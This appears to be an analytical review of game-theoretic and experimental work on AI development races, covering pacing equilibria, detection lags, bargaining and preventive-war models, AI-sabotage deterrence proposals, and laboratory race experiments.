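*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the kind of restraint that the heads of several AI companies endorsed in September 2026. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can support, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is positive whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, even if that firm has paused, and zero otherwise. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

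If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, firm 1 earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂) per unit of time, with α greater than β, and firm 2's profits mirror this. Suppose that both start on the threshold and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. In multiples of current profit, permanent pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

to each firm, and permanent racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Racing raises the growth rate of both firms' profits by (1 − g)(α − β), but it exposes them to the hazard λ. If λ is below this increase, the firms prefer to race together. In that case permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing alone.

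If λ is above that level but no higher than (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but if one always races, the other does best to race too. If λ is higher still, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 extends these three regions to hazards that grow as capability rises further above the threshold, by converting each such hazard into an equivalent constant one.

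With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.7 lies between them, so pacing and racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.37. Faster safety work lowers both boundaries. At g = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.7 would rule out permanent racing.

Pacing is harder for a firm that is ahead, because its rival races until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader with a small lead slows to the threshold, knowing that its rival will race past once the two are level. Slowing is worth 0.340 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing immediately. The leader will give up its lead only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and it cannot learn this by observing the rival's present speed.

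Restraint also has to begin early. Suppose two tied firms are already above the threshold, and the hazard is 0.7. They could pause until safety catches up, but they would lose growth and remain in danger while they waited. The formulas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* imply that they do better to race forever if the pause would last more than about 0.07 units of time.

Firms that can watch each other can also sustain more dangerous bargains. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

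### How long an acceleration can stay secret

AI companies test and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, before a model becomes public. Before release, the model earns nothing and poses no danger. If a firm accelerates in secret, its rival continues pacing for L units of time and then starts to race, but the first firm keeps the lead it built.

With a constant hazard of 0.7 and the other values as before, their formula for what this deviation is worth simplifies to

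B(L) = 0.455 − 0.084e^(−2.2L).

Secretly accelerating is worth 0.37 with no lag, the same as racing together, and 0.43 at a lag of 0.5. It matches the 0.40 from pacing when the lag, L, is about 0.2, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. The table shows the same calculation for other hazards.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Longest lag that allows pacing |
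|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | Pacing impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.33 or less | Any |

If racing together doubled each firm's profits every year, a lag of 0.2 would be about three and a half months. But firms in this example would value a dollar of next year's profit at only about 12 cents, so this lag is no guide to how quickly real developers must detect each other's progress.

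The table shows that how quickly firms must detect acceleration depends heavily on the danger. When the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short lag in detection can make pacing unsustainable. When the hazard is high enough, a firm would regret accelerating even if nobody ever found out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. This would shorten the lag but wouldn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

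The assumption that an unreleased model cannot cause a disaster probably makes secrecy look too attractive. If it can, a firm that accelerates in secret bears some of the danger sooner. But a model that does useful research inside the company can strengthen the firm's lead before anyone else sees it, which would make secrecy more attractive.

### When news about danger ends restraint

In these models, seeing what rivals do helps firms keep pacing, but learning how dangerous racing is can lead them to stop. At a hazard of 0.3, each firm gets 0.43 from racing and 0.40 from pacing. Disaster is certain to happen eventually if they race forever, but the firms discount the distant future and count only their own lost profits. Learning that the hazard is low may therefore benefit the firms and harm everyone else.

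Suppose the firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 and can immediately see each other's speed. Without more information, each firm's expected payoff is 0.39 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so they can sustain pacing and there is no disaster. Now suppose a reliable report reveals the true hazard. If it is 0.9, they can go on pacing. If it is 0.3, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium and they race. The report raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.40 to about 0.42, but it also raises the chance of an eventual disaster from zero to one half. The value of the information is therefore positive for the firms but could be strongly negative for the public.

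The result changes if the two possible hazards are 0.3 and 0.7. Racing is then worth slightly more than 0.40 on average, so uninformed firms race and a disaster is certain in the end. A report that the hazard is 0.7 makes pacing possible and could halve the chance of disaster. The report's effect depends on what the firms believed beforehand, as it did for the two laboratories in the opening example.

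A forecast of AI progress may affect pacing by changing how much firms think capability is worth. If both firms come to believe that α is 2.5 instead of 2, racing at a hazard of 0.7 becomes worth 0.45 and pacing 0.44. Pacing then collapses, even though each firm can see everything the other does. Observation helps firms show restraint only while they both prefer it, and they may stop preferring it when the rewards of progress seem to grow.

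Bad news about danger does not always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a danger that persists after both firms have stopped, so that stopping prevents it only from getting worse. A firm now stops when the growth rate of its profits is no more than

λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is how fast further progress raises the hazard. Suppose profits grow at 0.5, r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.2. At a background hazard of 0.1, the expression equals 1 and the firm stops. At a background hazard of 0.9 it equals 0.2 and the firm continues, because it has little future left to protect. A report could therefore encourage racing if it convinced developers that a catastrophe was likely whatever they did. One that showed how much worse the next step would make things should have the opposite effect.

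### Waiting until the technology is safer

In the pacing model, firms cannot speed up or slow down safety work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that choose between using a risky technology now and waiting to learn how to use it safely. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which its rival can see, and each period it may move up a level by chance. At the first two levels, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. At the third, the technology is safe and sure to work. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is again enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

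A state may gain by acting early even when it knows that its rival is waiting. Suppose both are at the second level. If they wait for the safe version, each wins half the time and has an expected loss of e/2. An early attempt with the weaker version has a 45% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. Winning reduces the state's expected loss by e/2, while a disaster increases it by 1 − e/2, so the attempt is worthwhile whenever enmity exceeds 0.2. Seeing that a rival has not yet acted gives little reassurance, because a successful first move ends the game before the other state can respond.

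Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, one state leads the other. If using the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states hold off while one is behind, and use only the weaker version if they draw level. Below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version available to them. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. News that the technology was less dangerous than feared would have the same effect on behaviour. Larger improvements do reduce the overall risk, because once both states always use the most powerful version they have, making it safer no longer changes their behaviour.

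A state that is behind may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. If enmity is high and the lagging state has a reasonable chance of success with what it already knows, it gambles, but it would be more careful if it caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result, although the finding is exploratory and the risk fell only on the player who took it. If enmity is moderate or the lagging state is weak, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up.

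According to the draft, if secrets became impossible to keep, hostile rivals might draw level and become more careful, but weak states might also learn enough to start gambling. A state with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it before it disappeared. Openness about technical knowledge changes what rivals can do, so its effects are less predictable than those of openness about whether a rival has slowed down.

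### Pausing out of self-interest

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes a common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), which is that each country would do better to race whatever its rival did. Its model has two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, in which case both states suffer a loss of C. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

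Suppose the states are level, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and σ, the amount of luck in the race, is 0.1. Under the preprint's formulas, if C is below about 1.6, each state does better to race, whatever its rival does. If C is above about 8.9, each does better to pause, even if its rival races. Between those values, each prefers to do the same as its rival. Roussel and colleagues call this middle range a world of trust. Reliable information about a rival's conduct would be most useful there, although the states in the model cannot observe each other and respond.

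A lead can undo this. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, each regardless of what the other does. Seeing the leader pause would therefore not change the trailing state's decision.

Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing, but their formulas don't support this. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the two boundaries for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states pause more readily. However, one state always wins in their model, which means superintelligence is always possible, and σ measures only how far luck can outweigh a lead. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model. Adding a chance that neither state could succeed would leave the boundaries unchanged, because it would reduce the expected gains and dangers of racing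 in the same proportion. The calculation therefore repeats the earlier result that luck makes close rivals more careful.

The word "moratorium" is also too strong for what the model describes, which is a choice between fast and careful development. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them goes on to achieve superintelligence safely. Neither state would get the prize under a lasting ban, so the model does not show that such a ban would be in their interest.

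### More firms, disputed dangers and false alarms

Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit for a fully visible race also holds with more than two firms, since every firm still active sees each stop. But trusting that all rivals are rational gets harder as their number grows. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all five are is only 59%, and a single reckless firm is enough for the danger to remain.

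Both of their models also assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it. Information about a rival's conduct can support restraint only once the firms agree to some extent about the danger. Suppose that, in the pacing example, one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9. The first expects to do better by racing than by pacing, so it accelerates even if it can see the second firm pacing. If they shared their evidence and both settled on a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing would become possible again, provided the lag was no more than 0.09. If they settled on 0.4, both would race.

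In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms can also see exactly where the safety threshold lies. Real developers disagree about how much capability their safety work can support, so a company may believe it is pacing while its rival believes it is racing. When detection is slow, the strategy that sustains pacing has a firm race forever once it observes any departure from pacing. Signals in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models may arrive late but are always accurate. If signals were ambiguous, that strategy could turn an honest disagreement about safety into a race, while a more forgiving one would leave more room to cheat.

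## Bargaining models: private information, shifting power and preventive conflict

The models so far let rivals race, slow down or stop, but governments can also attack each other. A state that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it, bomb it or threaten to do so, and its choice depends partly on what it expects the project to achieve and how soon. Political scientists model such decisions as bargaining that may break down, and in these models better information can either prevent a war or cause one.

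### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

War destroys things both sides value, so two states that agreed on its likely result would do better to settle on those terms without fighting. Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what prevents such a settlement.

In his example, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to a fight. If A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost A a share a of the prize and B a share b, the range for A's share runs from

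p − a to p + b.

The range exists however unequal the two sides are, because it comes from the damage war does. The prize doesn't have to be divisible either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war but without the damage. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

### Private information and bluffing

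States may fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range if they disagree about who would win. If both were certain of victory in the $100 example, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split could give both that much. With these costs, a deal is possible only if their estimated chances of winning add up to 140% or less. Fearon describes a disagreement larger than that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once.

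States could correct such mistakes by sharing what they know, but they often gain by bluffing. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, and war would cost A 0.1 of the prize. It would cost B either 0.05 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight. B would accept a demand for 0.55 of the prize in either case. B would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is high and would otherwise fight, so this demand gives A 0.65 on average. A therefore demands 0.9, despite the even chance of war.

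B could announce that its costs are low, but it would say so even if they were high, so A learns nothing from the announcement. B can make the claim more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops. But Fearon argues that such signals are often informative because they create a real risk of war, which a less determined state would avoid.

If an inspector could reveal B's true cost, A would demand 0.55 when it was low and 0.9 when it was high, and there would be no war. The information would be worth 0.075 on average, the expected damage from fighting. All of that gain would go to A, so B has no reason to invite the inspector. If A already thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is low, B has a reason to keep the inspector out. A would then make the safe demand without an inspection, and the only effect of an inspection on B would be a higher demand when its cost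 was high.

Secrecy can also have military value. Fearon notes that Japan could not prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without revealing how it planned to win. In Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's model in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), states choose their armaments in secret before they bargain. If a state's armaments were entirely predictable, its rival would offer terms to match, and the state could then save money by secretly buying fewer weapons. States therefore have reason to keep their armaments unpredictable, even though this creates a risk of war.

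On this account, revealing capabilities makes conflict less likely. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence. Satellites can help a government estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but they can't show which algorithms run there or what the resulting models can do. This uncertainty will grow if companies keep their best models internal for longer, but an evaluation that both governments trusted could reduce it.

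It is uncertain how much shared information would help. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firmness as evidence that their own side was less likely to win. He suggests that leaders may disagree about relative power mainly because they reason differently about a complicated question. If so, two governments could read the same AI evaluation and still disagree. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

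### How an accurate forecast can cause a war

States sometimes go to war because they have learned more about each other. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, which made war more likely.

Powell attributes such cases to a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. A shift in power is the clearest example. Suppose states A and B must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and a state that wins today keeps both prizes. A's probability of winning is 0.7 today but will fall to 0.1 tomorrow. Each day B makes an offer, and A accepts it or fights.

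If nobody foresees the fall in A's strength, both sides expect A to remain strong. Fighting today is worth 1.3 to A (0.7 × 2 − 0.1). If A doesn't fight, it expects at least 0.6 from tomorrow's bargaining, so B can avoid war by offering it 0.7 today. Tomorrow A discovers that it is weak and has to accept a share of zero, because war would then be worth zero to it too.

If an accurate forecast reveals the fall, B can offer A all of today's prize, but A knows that it will get nothing tomorrow. Peace is worth at most 1.0 to A and war is still worth 1.3, so A attacks. Even if A could get the best terms that B would accept tomorrow, it would gain only 0.2 more, for a total of 1.2, which is less than the value of war.

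| What the states know | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresees the fall | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Both foresee the fall | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The forecast helps A by 0.6 and hurts B by 0.8. The difference of 0.2 is the value lost in the war. Both would prefer to war a binding agreement that gave A all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, which would leave A with 1.4 and B with 0.6. But once B is strong, nothing would force B to hand over the 0.4.

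The comparison in the table makes the forecast look slightly worse than it is, because it assumes that A was completely wrong beforehand. If both sides instead know there is a 30% chance that A's power will fall, A demands 0.88 today to cover the risk, B agrees, and there is no war. A perfect forecast causes a war in the 30% of cases in which it predicts the fall, so the average loss is 0.06. The loss resembles the Hirshleifer effect, since the forecast arrives before the two sides have agreed on a bargain that insures A against the fall.

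If q is the probability of the fall, the forecast lowers the two states' combined payoff by 0.2q when q is below one half. When q is above one half, A would attack if it had no forecast. The forecast then raises the combined payoff by 0.2(1 − q), because A holds back when it learns that its power will last. The effect of the forecast changed sign in the same way in the opening example of the two laboratories.

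Fearon stresses that the declining state in such cases fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily a future attack. He thinks German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger, though he doubts that this alone caused the war.

Powell gives a general condition for such a breakdown. Let M be what the rising state can secure by fighting now, M′ what it can secure by fighting in the next period, δ the weight that the states give to the next period, and S the bargaining surplus, which is the amount that peace saves. No peaceful bargain can hold if

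δM′ − M > S.

In the two-day example, what B can secure rises by 0.3, from 0.5 today to 0.8 tomorrow, while peace saves only 0.2. A forecast can therefore be dangerous if it leads states to expect a shift in power larger than their losses from a war.

### When the rising state can still stop

So far we have assumed that no one controls B's rise. But a state usually gains power by building something, and it might choose not to build it if it expected to be attacked. Suppose B's rise depends on a secret weapon. If A can see the work begin, A will attack, and B will get 0.5 from the war. B can get 0.7 by not building the weapon, so it holds back and there is no war. If B can build the weapon unseen, it gets 1.3 before the cost of the weapon, so it is tempted to try.

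Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed this argument in a 2014 paper in *International Organization*. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the paper to a wider audience. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails if military investments are fully visible. If they aren't, a worried state may attack a rival it suspects of arming, and the suspicion may be wrong. Here information about what a rival is doing prevents war, but a forecast that the rival will rise and can't be stopped may cause one.

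A state often knows that its rival has a weapons programme but not how far it has got. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model this situation in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), where one state tries to develop a nuclear weapon and another observes its progress imperfectly. In the model, the danger of war depends on how close the observer thinks the programme is to completion.

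A small calculation shows why the estimated date matters. Suppose an attack would cost the observer 10 and a completed weapon would cost it 60. There is also a 20% chance each year that the rival will abandon the programme. If h is the chance that the rival completes the weapon within a year, waiting that long and then attacking if necessary has an expected cost of

60h + 10(0.8 − h) = 8 + 50h.

This is less than the 10 from attacking now only if h is below 4%. An intelligence report that raised the estimate of h from 2% to 10% would lead the observer to attack. A report that lowered the estimate from 10% to 2% would persuade the observer to wait, so news of a longer timeline can prevent an attack.

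### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that the threat of sabotage can deter such bids.

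The argument in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all the others. According to the paper, a country that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining one. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking its promises, so they would have a reason to act beforehand. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They note that states would have this incentive if they merely believed that AGI would bring such an advantage, so a mistaken forecast could have the same effect as a correct one.

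Sabotage is attractive because it is less destructive than war. In the two-day example, suppose sabotage lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 and, if it works, keeps A's chance of winning at 0.7 tomorrow. If B also concedes all of today's prize, A prefers sabotage to war as long as sabotage works at least 59% of the time. B then gets at most 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would get by never starting the project, so the threat of sabotage deters B if A can detect the project in time.

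The replies to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang question whether real sabotage would meet these conditions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes the proposal would need to deter anyone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

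The two-day example supports the point about nuclear weapons. If each side lost more than 0.4 by fighting, instead of 0.1, A would rather take today's prize and decline later than attack, even with a perfect forecast. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A war over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, might also begin without either side deciding to attack the other's data centres.

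Sabotage may also work best as a surprise, which would reward striking first. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side's costs are 0.1, a state that would win 65% of the time by attacking first and 35% of the time by defending gains 0.3 from moving first, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.2. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

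The threat of sabotage also has to last. Powell describes how the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely can exceed the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat it poses. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Governments relying on sabotage would have to keep watching each other's laboratories and maintain the means to disable them for as long as superintelligence remained possible, and some might come to prefer a single larger attack.

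### When a timeline forecast predicts a loss of power

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2029 is about how far away it is. It resembles the forecast in the two-day example only if readers also believe that one particular state will get there first and gain an advantage that others can neither match nor bargain away.

Suppose A and B are equally strong today. Powerful AI will arrive tomorrow and make tomorrow's prize worth 3 instead of 1, and whichever state gets it first will have a 90% chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each side 0.1, as before, so a war today, whose winner takes both days' prizes, is worth 1.9 to A. A can expect 2.6 tomorrow if it gets the AI first, but only 0.2 if B does. With even odds, A expects 1.4 tomorrow and will keep the peace in return for 0.5 today. If B has a 90% chance of being first, A expects only 0.44 tomorrow and will fight today even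 if B offers it all of today's prize. The same is true whenever B's chance of being first is above about 71%.

Publishing only a forecast date is therefore less dangerous than also publishing a ranking that shows one state far ahead. Such a ranking tends to calm a patent race, where a company that gives up can move into another market, but a government that expects to lose its security may attack instead.

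A larger future prize can also make conflict more likely, because the rising state can't offer any more today even though it would in principle have more to share. If A were as strong as its rival today but certain to lose the race, it would accept a peaceful decline when tomorrow's prize was worth 1, but not when it was worth 3. A forecast that AI will transform the economy could therefore increase the danger even if it left the expected balance of power unchanged.

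Governments may not believe such forecasts. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and suggest that this complacency may make preventive war less likely. If they are right, a convincing public forecast would remove some of that protection against war. But not all policymakers are complacent, since Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

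There is also reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others think that spies would soon erase any lead. Forecasters rarely say much about either possibility, but the risk of preventive conflict depends on both at least as much as on the date they forecast. A forecast that discussed them would give a worried government more reason to wait.

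Transparency about current capabilities has mixed effects for the same reason. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that more common knowledge would probably reduce the risk of war, but warns that a country could become more alarmed by what it learned about a rival. For example, an evaluation may settle a dispute about which country is stronger now but also reveal that one of them will be much stronger in two years.

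### Slower shifts, shared prizes and guarantees

Spreading a shift in power over a longer period can make it harmless. In Powell's model of a long series of bargains, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If the states are very patient, they fight whenever the rising state's chance of victory grows in a single period by Δ, where

Δ(1 − d) > d.

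If war destroys a tenth of the total, the limit is about 0.11 per period. A rise of 0.6 in one period leads to war, but six rises of 0.1 do not, because the declining state can make a small, acceptable concession each time. This gives governments a reason unrelated to technical safety to slow an AI project. It also suggests that a forecast of gradual progress is less dangerous than a forecast of a sudden jump, even if both end at the same level of capability.

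Sharing the source of power can also remove the motive for war. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to transfer some of its new strength to its rival to avoid an attack. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let others make compensating gains. In the two-day example, it would be enough to give A a 40% chance of winning tomorrow. A could then expect at least 0.3 tomorrow, so receiving all of today's prize would bring it to the 1.3 it expects from war. B would get 0.7 instead of the 0.5 from war. For AI, the equivalent might be access to the same models or chips, though a state can revoke access to models that run on its own computers. Sharing a system would also spread any dangerous capabilities it had.

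A promise to share the profits is easier to make but harder to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways to make promises credible. Reliable lie detection could show whether leaders intended to keep a treaty, and developers could build a superintelligence that refused to help its own country dominate others. Lie detection seems weaker, because a sincere leader may change course after gaining an overwhelming advantage, or a successor may do so. A superintelligence that refused would constrain later leaders too, but the promise would be credible only if foreign governments could check that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could remove it. Those checks may reveal information that the developer needs to keep secret for its own security.

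Even a credible guarantee about the use of power would not reassure a government that mainly feared its rival would lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues consider this the new danger in an AI race, since the rival's good intentions do not protect against it. The government would also need evidence that the AI was safe. But a disaster would harm the leading state too, so that state has a reason to slow down that the rising state in Fearon's model lacks.

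## Experiments and simulation games

The models so far assume that rivals calculate well and expect each other to do so. Experimenters can test this by paying people to compete in races and controlling the prize, the distance to the finish and what each player knows. The players compete for a few dollars and don't run AI companies, so the results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

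### Effort when rivals are level

Kassab and Xie had 94 people in Montreal play ten patent races each, against a new, randomly chosen opponent every time. The first to reach 16 points won five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents. If both players bought something, each got a bonus point. They could see each other's past choices and points.

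In theory, tied players should buy two points every round, and anyone two or more points behind should give up. Tied players did buy the most, about 1.7 points a round, compared with 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. But players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so followers spent a good deal on races they had little chance of winning.

Half of the races were shorter, starting eight points closer to the finish. The theory predicts that this makes no difference to effort, but players bought 1.34 points a round in the short races and 1.19 in the long ones. Some groups played the short races first and others played the long ones first, and the order mattered. The table shows the average points bought per round.

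| Races | Everyone, long race | Everyone, short race | Level players, long race | Level players, short race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Last five | 1.03 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 1.85 |

Inexperienced players worked about equally hard in short and long races. Experienced players worked harder in the short races, partly because followers in the long races bought so little. When tied, experienced players bought only about a tenth more in the short races, whereas effort nearly doubles close to the finish in Vickers's model. However, they were already near the two-point limit and had little room to speed up. Players always knew the distance, so the experiment doesn't measure how people react to learning it.

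Other patent-race experiments also had mixed results. In 2002 Daniel Zizzo published a test of Harris and Vickers's model. Tied players invested more near the end, but investment generally rose as players progressed, so being tied may not have been the reason. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind.

In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (2010), Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the rules decide whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched as leader. Players responded to such changes much less than the theory predicts, and most versions of the game tended towards an entrenched leader. Players invested most when rivals were close, but Breitmoser and colleagues could largely explain this by assuming that people make mistakes, and make them less often when they have more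 to lose. These results are a reason to distrust exact thresholds in race models, such as the detection lag beyond which pacing suddenly becomes impossible.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could do their research jointly or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the concern that restraint weakens as the prize gets closer, although the players were cooperating on research, not agreeing to slow down.

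### Telling people where they stand

*Feedback and incentives* (Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval, 2009) tested whether learning about their relative performance changes how people behave. Participants earned either a fixed rate for each piece of work or a tournament prize. Some heard nothing about how they compared with others, some heard halfway through and some received continuous updates.

Feedback did not improve performance overall. In the tournaments, people who were far behind almost never quit and those in front did not slacken, contrary to what the discouragement effect in contest theory predicts. But feedback lowered the quality of the weaker performers' work under both pay schemes. If AI developers reacted similarly, a public ranking might not slow down a developer that was behind, but it could make its work more careless. This is only an analogy, since poor work in the experiment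 put nobody in danger.

Some studies find that feedback raises effort, others find gains only in particular settings, and Barankay (2012) found that productivity rose when people stopped receiving it. How a contest awards prizes may explain part of this disagreement. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) compared repeated small prizes with a single large prize that took past performance into account. With repeated prizes, laggards worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, which they call a revenge effect. With a single prize, they found an intimidation effect among laggards. A race for one decisive AI breakthrough looks more like the single prize, while competition over successive model releases looks more like the repeated prizes.

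Some laboratory evidence also supports Morris and Shin's concern that people give public signals too much weight. In one experimental market, traders could buy imperfect private information. When the experimenters added a free but also imperfect public signal, traders bought less private information and relied too heavily on the public signal, even though the rules didn't reward them for matching each other. Prices became less informative as a result.

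The Hirshleifer effect seems to have had much less direct testing. An experimenter could test it by letting some pairs agree to share their winnings before learning who will win, and letting others agree only afterwards. The harm would be more unequal earnings within the pairs that learn first, but average earnings would not fall because the news doesn't change the total.

### The 2026 AI race experiment

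In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, gave players a choice between speed and safety, which none of the experiments above did. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, through the online platform Prolific and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won £2, and the two split it if they tied.

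A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. If the players tied, each faced this risk, but a player who lost the race did not.

These rules make even a tiny lead decisive. In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn £1.18 each. Someone who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who never did would expect about £2, even with a maximum risk of 90%. But if both always chose Unsafe, each would expect only 54p at a maximum of 60%, and 14p at 90%. (At 10% each would expect £1.22, so mutual recklessness would do them no harm.)

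Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how they played. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both treatments, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour.

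Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% treatment, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. It is hard to interpret because the treatments ran on different dates and attracted different people. South Africans, for example, made up 69% of players in the 10% treatment but only 23% in the 60% treatment.

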